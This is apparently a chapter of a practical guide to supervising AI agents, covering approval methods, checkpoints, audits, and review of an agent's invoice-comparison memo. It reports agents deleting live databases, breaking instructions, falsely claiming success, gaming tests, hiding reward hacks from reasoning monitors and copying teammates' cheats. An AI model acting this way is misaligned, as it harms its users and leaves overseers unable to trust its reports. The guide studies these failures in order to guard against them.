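The plan looks fine but has five serious faults. The manager can answer each question in the table by pointing to something in the plan, which isn't possible with "Does this look right?"

| Question | Fault in this plan | Correction |
|---|---|---|
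| Is a step missing? | Nothing compares the 47 files with the 48 that should exist, or the table with the invoice totals | Count the files by supplier and month in step 1, and check the totals after step 3 |
| Does any step need the result of a later one? | Step 4 averages prices before steps 5 to 7 have made them comparable | Move the averaging after step 7 |
| What does the plan assume without testing it? | Step 6 assumes that similar names mean the same product | Use the warehouse's product list, and send unmatched items to the manager |
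| Can the agent undo every action? | Step 2 deletes original files | Mark duplicates in the table and leave the files alone |
| How would anyone know that a step had worked? | Step 12 names nothing to check the memo against | Recalculate the saving from the table, and compare each price in the memo with its invoices |

The order of the steps matters. If a supplier bills tape at $3 a roll one month and $90 for a case of 36 the next, step 4 gives an average of $46.50, which is neither the price of a roll nor the price of a case. Converting the units afterwards can't fix the average, because it no longer shows which part came from rolls and which from cases.

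In step 6, the agent may miss that "B-40 carton" and "medium box" are the same product, or treat two suppliers' "medium box" as the same product when the sizes differ. In step 2, a file that looks like a duplicate may be a corrected invoice with the same number, so the agent could delete the only version with the right price.

The manager can send the five corrections back in one message and ask for the whole plan again, because moving one step can break another. If the new plan is sound, the agent should start work without further minor edits to it.

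## Supervising the agent while it works

A run can go wrong even with a sound plan, so the manager has to decide how closely to supervise the agent. They can approve every action before it happens, approve only the risky ones, review the work at checkpoints, or watch and interrupt. A checkpoint is a point set in advance where the agent stops or saves its work so that someone can check it.

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | When it fits |
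|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | In principle, any harmful action before it happens | Constant interruption, and attention that soon fades | A short job on something nobody could restore |
| Approve only risky actions | Deletions, payments, messages to outsiders | Little time, but someone has to define "risky", and the filter will miss cases | Nearly every project, alongside another method |
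| Stop at checkpoints | Missing data, wrong assumptions, work nobody asked for | A few minutes per stop, plus waiting if the person is away | Projects whose steps have results that a person can check |
| Watch and interrupt | Misunderstandings and bad approaches, soon after they start | The person's full attention | Debugging, or the first run of an unfamiliar job |

Most projects need checkpoints for reviewing results and a separate safeguard for actions that can't be undone. If an agent averages prices without the December invoice, none of the actions it asks to take is dangerous, so the manager could rightly approve each one and still get the wrong recommendation. A checkpoint would catch the missing invoice, but it would come too late to stop an e-mail to a supplier.

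Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Someone who reviewed only those would get about one approval request for every 125 actions. The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the job.

Developers mostly intervene for reasons that approving individual actions wouldn't address. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.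 The respondents came largely from LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Many users also find supervision demanding. In the same survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

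### How people supervise in practice

The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In early 2026, its median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled. These numbers predate the current models, which can work alone for much longer.

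Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. A typical session had four turns, with about ten actions in each. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

More experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions manually but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this exceeds 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic explains that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something looks wrong. Because the figures compare users at different stages, people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

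People can intervene less often without getting worse results. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But people still often intervene in long tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers did so in over half of their successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% offer a choice between approaches, 13% clarify a vague request and 12% ask for missing passwords or access. A better brief could prevent many of the stops in the last two groups, which make up a quarter of the total. Anthropic warns that the agent may also ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should, so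 a manager can't rely on it to stop when an invoice is missing.

Knowing the subject helps when a run gets into trouble. In troubled sessions, experts reached a success that Anthropic could verify, for example from passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Expertise here means command of the task, not programming skill, so a finance manager who knows the suppliers could count as an expert. But Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected it, so the measure may partly reflect how well the session was going.

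### Why approval becomes a habit

A user who had to approve every action in a typical session would answer 40 requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%.

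An experiment in the same article is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which can simply reflect that most commands are harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

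After 50 harmless requests, reading each one carefully has taken the user time and caught no problems. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because plans come up less often than these requests and contain choices that people can disagree with. That rate doesn't show whether users reject the right plans. In the study of GPT-3.5's plans, participants trusted flawed plans about as much as correct ones.

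The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product, auto mode. Auto mode is an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans.

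Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the total to just 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode also did better in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who they were or what they were working on.

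Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful with its actions. But inspecting diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, was associated with closer review of several sensitive types of action.

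A manager should therefore keep approval requests rare and make each one easy to judge. For example, a manager who doesn't program can judge a request to send a specific e-mail to a supplier, because it shows nearly everything that matters, but would learn almost nothing from a request to run a 40-line program.

### How runs go wrong

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions, using a language model to find where developers corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 cases that survived a second check, 38% involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction, 27% misreading what the developer wanted, and 23% misreporting its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Some cases fell into more than one group.

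Most of these failures wasted effort and trust without damaging anything, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But where the conversation showed a fix, the agent had noticed the problem unprompted only 3% of the time. That figure is low partly because the study didn't count mistakes that agents corrected before anyone complained. It still suggests that users usually have to point out the mistakes that reach them.

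Failures became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but in a growing share of them the agent violated instructions or falsely reported progress. Automated tests of the finished code may miss both problems.

In a long project, four patterns are worth watching for:

| What goes wrong | How it might show in the invoice project | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the goal | The agent starts redesigning the invoice archive | One step at a time, each with its own acceptance criteria |
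| Lost state | The agent forgets that the manager has already confirmed a product match | A progress file outside the conversation |
| A dead end | The agent tries the same unreadable scan again and again, and the table stops growing | A limit on attempts, then a return to a saved state |
| A false finish | The agent reports that all totals match, but there is no list of totals | An independent audit of the files |

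Agents lose track of earlier work because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In a long run, the harness (the software that runs the agent) may shorten or drop older parts of the conversation, including decisions that still matter. Wu and colleagues found that 25% of developers often lost progress after an unexpected reset of this kind, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. They also found that 41% often saw agents say they had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

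### Progress files and independent audits

A progress file records what the project requires, what the agent has finished, where the evidence is and what remains. An agent that reads it before each step can start fresh, with one task and the few facts that task needs, instead of the whole earlier conversation.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that combines such a record with audits. A coordinating agent keeps the record and defines the next step and its acceptance criteria. A second agent carries out that step in a new conversation. A third agent inspects the resulting files or screens but may not change them. It sees the second agent's report but not its reasoning, and the report doesn't count as proof. The coordinator marks a step as complete only when the audit supports it.

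On WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, the system raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% with the same underlying harness. On command-line tasks, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, completing 12 of 34 long desktop tasks instead of 7, though that sample is small. These comparisons test the record, the fresh starts and the audits together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

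Two test runs show what the system prevents. In one, the ordinary agent recognized that a dialog box was not responding but kept trying it for more than 400 steps. The new system recorded the failure, and later agents worked on the missing evidence instead. In the other, the agent had to apply heading styles through a word processor's menus. The ordinary agent edited the file directly and stopped when the headings looked right, so it scored zero. With the new system, the agent used the menus, and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings.

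Audits can increase or reduce total token use. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench and 24% fewer on the command-line tasks. On a subset of 17 games, it tripled Qwen's token use but cut Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeated attempts. Gains were smaller on tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step, since an auditor can reject a wrong answer but can't give the agent a skill it lacks.

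### Returning to a saved state

When a run is stuck, going back to an earlier point may be better than continuing to make repairs. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved both the project's files and the agent's conversation before each decision. An agent that judged itself stuck could return to an earlier point of its choice with a note about what had failed.

Researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 acceptance criteria. The success rate with GPT-5.4 rose from 62.2% to 87.8%, with larger gains on tasks that took longer. In a separate test, they retried 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, starting each from the point where it was stuck. Continuing from there worked for 4 runs, and having the option to go back worked for 15.

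Versions with a part removed are useful for anyone who does this by hand:

| What the agent could restore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it carried on from where it was) | 62.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Conversation and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| All three | 87.8% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files was worse than carrying on, because the files still contained changes that were no longer in the agent's memory. A manager without special software can get much of the effect of rewinding both by copying the project folder at each checkpoint. If a later step fails, they can restore the copy, start a new conversation and describe in two or three sentences what went wrong.

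The gain may be smaller in an office, because the test system identified the first criterion the agent had missed after each failed submission, while the finance manager's agent may get no sign that anything is wrong. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the method raised the score from 78.7% to 83.1%. It also restores only the files in the project folder, so it can't recall a message or undo a change to an outside database.

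### How an agent deleted a live database

On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database while using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. Fortune (2026) reported the case, and Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the setup that already ran a course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

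The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of additions, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. While Claude was doing so, he transferred an archive containing the old state file. He didn't notice Claude unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform.

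Claude then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the automatic backups and the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored the data about 24 hours later.

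Grigorev was watching the agent, had already interrupted it once, and read its announcement before the damage happened. Another approval request would probably not have helped, because the command looked reasonable to someone who didn't know the list had changed.

Narrower permissions would have helped, since an agent that can list systems but not delete them can't make this mistake. Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and each night an automatic process restores one and checks that it works. Deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon adds another barrier.

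Making deletion reversible also protects against agents that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management company, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found a key on the user's computer that gave it access to the whole hosting account. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the data and now lets customers undo such deletions for 48 hours.

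Office files need the same protection. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. The invoice brief already limits the agent to copies, so the manager only has to add a backup in an account the agent can't open. Recovering from a mistaken deletion then takes a few minutes.

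### Checkpoints for the invoice project

With those protections in place, the manager doesn't need to approve ordinary actions. The agent could stop for the manager twice and use two further checkpoints that normally need nobody:

| Checkpoint | What happens | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| After collecting the invoices | The agent stops and shows a count by supplier and month | Every later figure depends on these files, and the manager can see the gap in December within a minute |
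| After cleaning the table | The agent saves a copy and continues, unless the lines of an invoice don't add up to its total | A program can check the arithmetic, and later steps can restart from here without reading the invoices again |
| After matching the item names | The agent stops and lists every match that the warehouse's product list doesn't confirm | A wrong match would leave all the invoice totals correct, and the manager knows the products |
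| After comparing the suppliers | A separate agent recalculates a sample of prices from the invoices, and work stops if they differ or the suppliers share too few items | This is the last chance to change the question or fix the figures before the agent writes a persuasive memo around them |

The agent doesn't need to stop for review after converting units, adding delivery charges or averaging prices. The manager has no special knowledge to add at these steps, and the later recalculation checks all three.

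If the manager finds a wrong match, they can explain it to the agent or correct the row themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers correct the work by hand when the change is simple or when they expect further instructions to be inefficient. If the mistake follows a pattern, such as confusing two box sizes, explaining it is better because the agent can look for other cases. Someone should check the table again after either kind of correction.

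Both stops come early. The work up to the matched item names would take a person 130 minutes, so an agent four times as fast would get there in about half an hour, plus time spent waiting for answers. A manager who starts the project at three on Friday could settle the missing invoice and the doubtful matches before going home. If the manager has already left, the agent can follow the brief's rule for missing information and wait an hour before continuing. It should then use only the confirmed matches and list the rest for Monday.

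## Reviewing the finished work

On Monday morning the manager finds a one-page memo and the price table behind it. The memo recommends moving the main contract from Alder, the current supplier, to Birch, on the grounds that Birch is 3.5% cheaper. Clear writing and tidy sums aren't enough to justify signing a one-year contract.

### Six steps and a planted error

The same review works for almost any project:

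1. Compare the result with the acceptance criteria, one criterion at a time.
2. Rerun or recompute the few results that the decision depends on.
3. Trace a sample of claims to their sources.
4. Inspect what the agent changed outside the request, such as files, messages and settings.
5. Look for what is missing.
6. Accept the work, return it with a named fault, or have the agent redo it.

Reviewers check the criteria first so they can return work that plainly fails one before recalculating anything. Steps 4 and 5 are easy to skip because nothing in the memo prompts reviewers to do them.

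To see what each step catches, suppose the memo contains a single error. On Friday, after the manager pointed out the gap in December, the agent searched the mailbox and found the missing invoice. It also found an emailed copy of Birch's November invoice, which was already in the folder as a scan. Text recognition had misread the scan's invoice number, B-1108, as 8-1108, so the agent took the copy for a separate invoice and put both in the table.

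Birch's prices rise and fall with the cost of cardboard, so the agent averaged them over the last three months. Alder charged an average of $1.00 a box over the same period.

| Birch's price per box | October | November | November (copy) | December | Average | Saving against Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's table | $1.04 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $1.02 | $0.965 | 3.5% |
| Without the duplicate | $1.04 | $0.90 | – | $1.02 | $0.987 | 1.3% |

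The brief allows a switch only if it would save at least 3% a year. Counting Birch's cheapest month twice raises the calculated saving above 3%, so the memo recommends leaving Alder when it should recommend staying. On 50,000 boxes a year, the memo estimates a saving of $1,750, but the company would really save about $670.

Friday's checkpoints would not have stopped this. The manager saw the file count before the agent searched the mailbox. Each copy's lines add up to its printed total, and a second agent comparing sampled prices with the invoices would find them all correct.

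Each of the first five review steps can also miss the duplicate, depending on how the manager carries it out:

| Step | A version that misses the duplicate | A version that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptance criteria | Confirm that each of the 48 invoices is in the table | Count the invoices in the table, and get 49 |
| 2. Key results | Recalculate Birch's average from the agent's table | Recalculate it from Birch's three original invoices |
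| 3. Sample of claims | Pick prices in the table and open the invoices they came from | Pick invoices and search for their lines in the table |
| 4. Changes outside the request | Confirm that the original files are intact and that no mail went out | List the files the agent added, and ask why there are two when one was missing |
| 5. What is missing | Reread the memo for gaps | Compare the table's total for Birch with the company's payments to Birch |

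The checks in the middle column are legitimate, and each would catch some other error. The checks in the right column succeed because they compare the agent's table with something the agent didn't produce, or with a number the manager set in advance. Recalculating an average from a faulty table confirms only that the division was correct.

The choice of sample also matters. If the manager picks five of the 49 table entries at random and opens their invoices, the duplicate could raise suspicion only if both copies are in the sample, and the chance of that is less than 1% (5/49 × 4/48). If the manager instead picks five invoices at random and searches the table for their lines, the chance of finding the duplicate is about 10%. Searching for the lines of the six invoices behind the recommendation, three from each supplier, always finds it.

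Random samples are better at detecting widespread faults, such as a program that misreads one kind of price. If a share e of the entries is wrong, a random sample of n entries contains at least one error with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − e)^n

A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen entries has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if one entry in ten is wrong, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. Finding no errors is therefore decent evidence that the table as a whole is sound, but poor evidence that any particular figure in the memo is right.

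In the last step, the manager should return the work to the agent if they can name the fault and the steps it affects. In this case the agent has to remove the copy from the saved table, look for other duplicates by date and amount, and run steps 5 to 12 of the plan again. If the manager finds unrelated faults in several steps, or finds that the agent reported a check it never ran, starting again from the original files is safer, because nobody knows which other results to trust. Either way, the figures in the new memo need to be recalculated, since a correction can change one that was right before.

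### Work that passes its tests

Unlike the finance manager, programmers can often test the result with a program, but they still reject much of the work that passes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how many of the changes that pass a benchmark's tests would not be merged in practice. A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change to shared code. The maintainers responsible for that code either merge it or ask for changes. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects and accepts any change that passes a set of tests.

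METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to keep the maintainers' inconsistency from lowering the agents' scores.

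Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Measured as a time horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance was about 50 minutes by the tests' standard and about 8 minutes by the maintainers'. Both estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers it well established that the tests greatly overstate the time horizons.

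The maintainers gave three main reasons for turning work down:

- **Core functionality.** The change did not fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Broken code elsewhere.** The change fixed the issue and damaged another part of the project.
- **Code quality.** The code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

A test can only detect faults that its author thought to look for. In the finance manager's case, tests could miss a memo that answers a slightly different question than the one asked, a comparison that overwrites last year's table, or a correct spreadsheet that nobody else in the office can follow.

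Newer models failed in less serious ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not work properly. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 hardly more often than those from 3.7 Sonnet, though many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so maintainers would probably reject a smaller share of changes today. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the models that led the field at their release.

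The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what agents can do. But some of the rules favored the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The jobs were also small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. A project of 5 to 20 steps has more places where work can pass a test and still be unusable.

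Tests can also fail good work. METR's maintainers found one such case among the 27 issues they checked for this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests in open-source projects are often too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. When work fails a test, it is worth checking whether the brief mentioned what the test requires.

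A worse problem arises when the agent tries to score well on the test instead of doing the task as intended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which did not involve programming, where a model could score highly by doing something the task's designers had not intended. Every model they tested took such shortcuts at a noticeable rate in most settings, with Grok 4 doing so the most and Claude models the least. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason raised the rate substantially.

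The invoice project has a loophole of this kind. One acceptance criterion requires the lines of each invoice to add up to its printed total. An agent that can't read one line of a blurred scan could add a line called "adjustment" to make up the difference. The invoice would then pass a program that compares totals, although a person who opened it would notice the problem immediately.

### Agent-written code in real projects

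Records from open-source projects look more favorable than METR's experiment. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests, which reorganize code without changing what it does. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) studied changes to build code, the instructions for assembling a program from its parts. Developers merged a large share of these too, with few edits, and some thanked the agent.

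These rates don't contradict METR's. In real projects, somebody chose which job to give the agent, may have improved the result before submitting it, and could answer reviewers' comments afterwards. Refactoring and build changes may also be easier to accept than bug fixes.

A high merge rate with few edits can mean that the work was good or that the review was light. *AI builds, We Analyze* found that some of the agents' changes removed "code smells" (signs of poor design) and others introduced new ones. When developers closed a refactoring change without merging it, they usually gave no reason, so it is hard to learn from the rejections.

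According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), human changes with more review activity are more likely to be merged, while agents' changes with more review activity are less likely to be. Perhaps discussion with a human contributor tends to improve the work, while a long discussion of an agent's change mostly means that something is wrong with it. For both groups, the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictor of whether a change was merged, so reviewers may be judging the submitter as much as the code.

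Reviewers also have to deal with work that nobody should have sent. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes that maintainers labeled as slop. One case it cites is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its rewards for security reports after a flood of AI-generated ones. A maintainer may need an hour to establish that such a report is worthless, even though the sender spent only a minute on it.

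Much less is known about what happens after the merge. Merge rates count accepted changes, but defects can take months to surface. Studies that inspect code without running it give mixed results. *Quality and Security Signals* cites work by Santa Molison and colleagues, who found that model-written solutions to Python tasks can contain fewer bug-type issues than human ones. On harder problems, though, the models introduced critical structural faults that are uncommon in human code. To learn whether agents' changes cause more problems in use, researchers would have to follow merged changes for a long time and compare them with human changes of similar size and difficulty.

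### How well people catch errors

In METR's study, competent maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, which is a reason for caution about reviewers as well as agents. They rated the changes they turned down as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The study covered only 47 changes, so the true approval rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower. Still, one reviewer's verdict on nearly finished work depends partly on luck, and a second opinion is worth having when a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

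A more dangerous weakness is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when the evidence at hand shows it is wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). One task asked for a business recommendation based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, even though, like the finance manager, they had all the material they needed to catch the mistake.

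Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After this training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and today's agents make fewer mistakes. But a long run of good work can make reviewers careless, as a long run of harmless permission requests did in Anthropic's test.

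As a precaution, reviewers can do part of the review before reading the conclusion. The manager could work out the average price from Birch's last three invoices on paper and compare it with Alder's before opening the memo. This takes a few minutes, and the manager would already have calculated 1.3% when they read "3.5% cheaper". Someone who reads a persuasive memo first will probably look for reasons why it is right.

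### The agent's account of its own work

Agents usually hand back a summary of what they did, and many products also show some of the model's written reasoning. Both help reviewers find their way around the work, but they are weak evidence that the work is right, because agents sometimes claim success too early, as they did in Tang and colleagues' records.

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes how a model can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, the model did some reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the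 run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was cheating a little less.

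In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure on its reasoning was very likely the cause. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes a similar problem in released models. A technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the training reward for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It is unclear how much this changed what those models disclose, and customers have no way to find out.

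Even without such training, an agent can break a rule and still produce output that looks compliant. *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* tested an agent from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial. The agent violated an explicit rule in 80% of runs with Gemini 3 and in 65% to 100% with other models, while its output looked compliant. A reviewer who read only the output would have approved most of those runs. The test covered one routine edge case, so these rates don't apply to agents in general.

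Models may take fewer shortcuts when they expect someone to check their work. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. The manager could add a sentence to the brief saying that someone will recalculate the result from the original invoices. This might help, provided that someone really does it.

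Asking for evidence that a person can open helps more. If the agent reports that "all totals match," a file listing each invoice number, its printed total and the sum of its lines lets the manager repeat the check. This file would also have 49 rows.

### Using another agent as the reviewer

A second agent can read all 48 invoices, which a manager is unlikely to do. AI reviewers can also be strict. In one experiment in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a reviewer that read agents' code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, all of the cheats were attempts to get past a single faulty test, and such attempts are easier to look for than an unknown error in a supplier comparison.

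The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the author, as the voting agents in the million-step puzzle sometimes made the same mistakes as each other. Suppose that 30% of memos are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors outside any blind spot it shares with the author. If they share no blind spot, 6% of memos are still wrong after the review. If half of the author's errors come from a shared blind spot, the reviewer catches none of those, and 18% of memos are still wrong.

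A model from another company may have different blind spots. The files the reviewer receives probably matter at least as much. Any model that gets only the memo and the table will approve the duplicate, because neither file contradicts it. The reviewing agent should get the original invoices, the payment records, the acceptance criteria and an instruction to report every figure it can't reproduce. It shouldn't get the first agent's reasoning, which might persuade it.

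Catching one agent's cheating does not always stop it from spreading to others. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models, using programming problems that each had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

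Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against later ones. In the experiment with the strict reviewer, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing an earlier cheat in the record, although the reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In their reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as permission, but the record also gave them working code for a test that honest code could not pass.

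Several of Vaid's variations suggest remedies:

| What changed | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| A new problem, same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% cheated again, against 32% without that history |
| A new problem, with a fresh agent that had only written notes | 39%, close to the 32% |
| One warning in the team chat, with one cheater in the team | Down from 61 of 80 agents to 12 |
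| Two warnings | Down to 2 of 80 |
| One warning after the record had accepted the cheat | 82% still cheated |

Someone who runs several agents on one project should therefore remove rejected work from the shared folder as well as label it, and start the next step with a fresh agent. Reporting the faulty check early is even better. The choice of model also makes a large difference. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

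The experiments all involved programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, but the finance manager's quarterly routine has a similar structure. If an "adjustment" line gets through review in March and the agent starts from the March files in June, it will find an accepted example of how to make a difficult invoice add up.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

Review becomes a different problem when agents produce results faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

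The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. By October 8 OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge.

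Between 2% and 3% of the manuscripts therefore had corrections within two days. This figure counts only the errors people had found by then, so it is not an error rate. If one mathematician could check a manuscript each working day, which is optimistic for new research, the remaining 719 would take nearly three years. OpenAI could publish them all at once, but other people had to do most of the checking.

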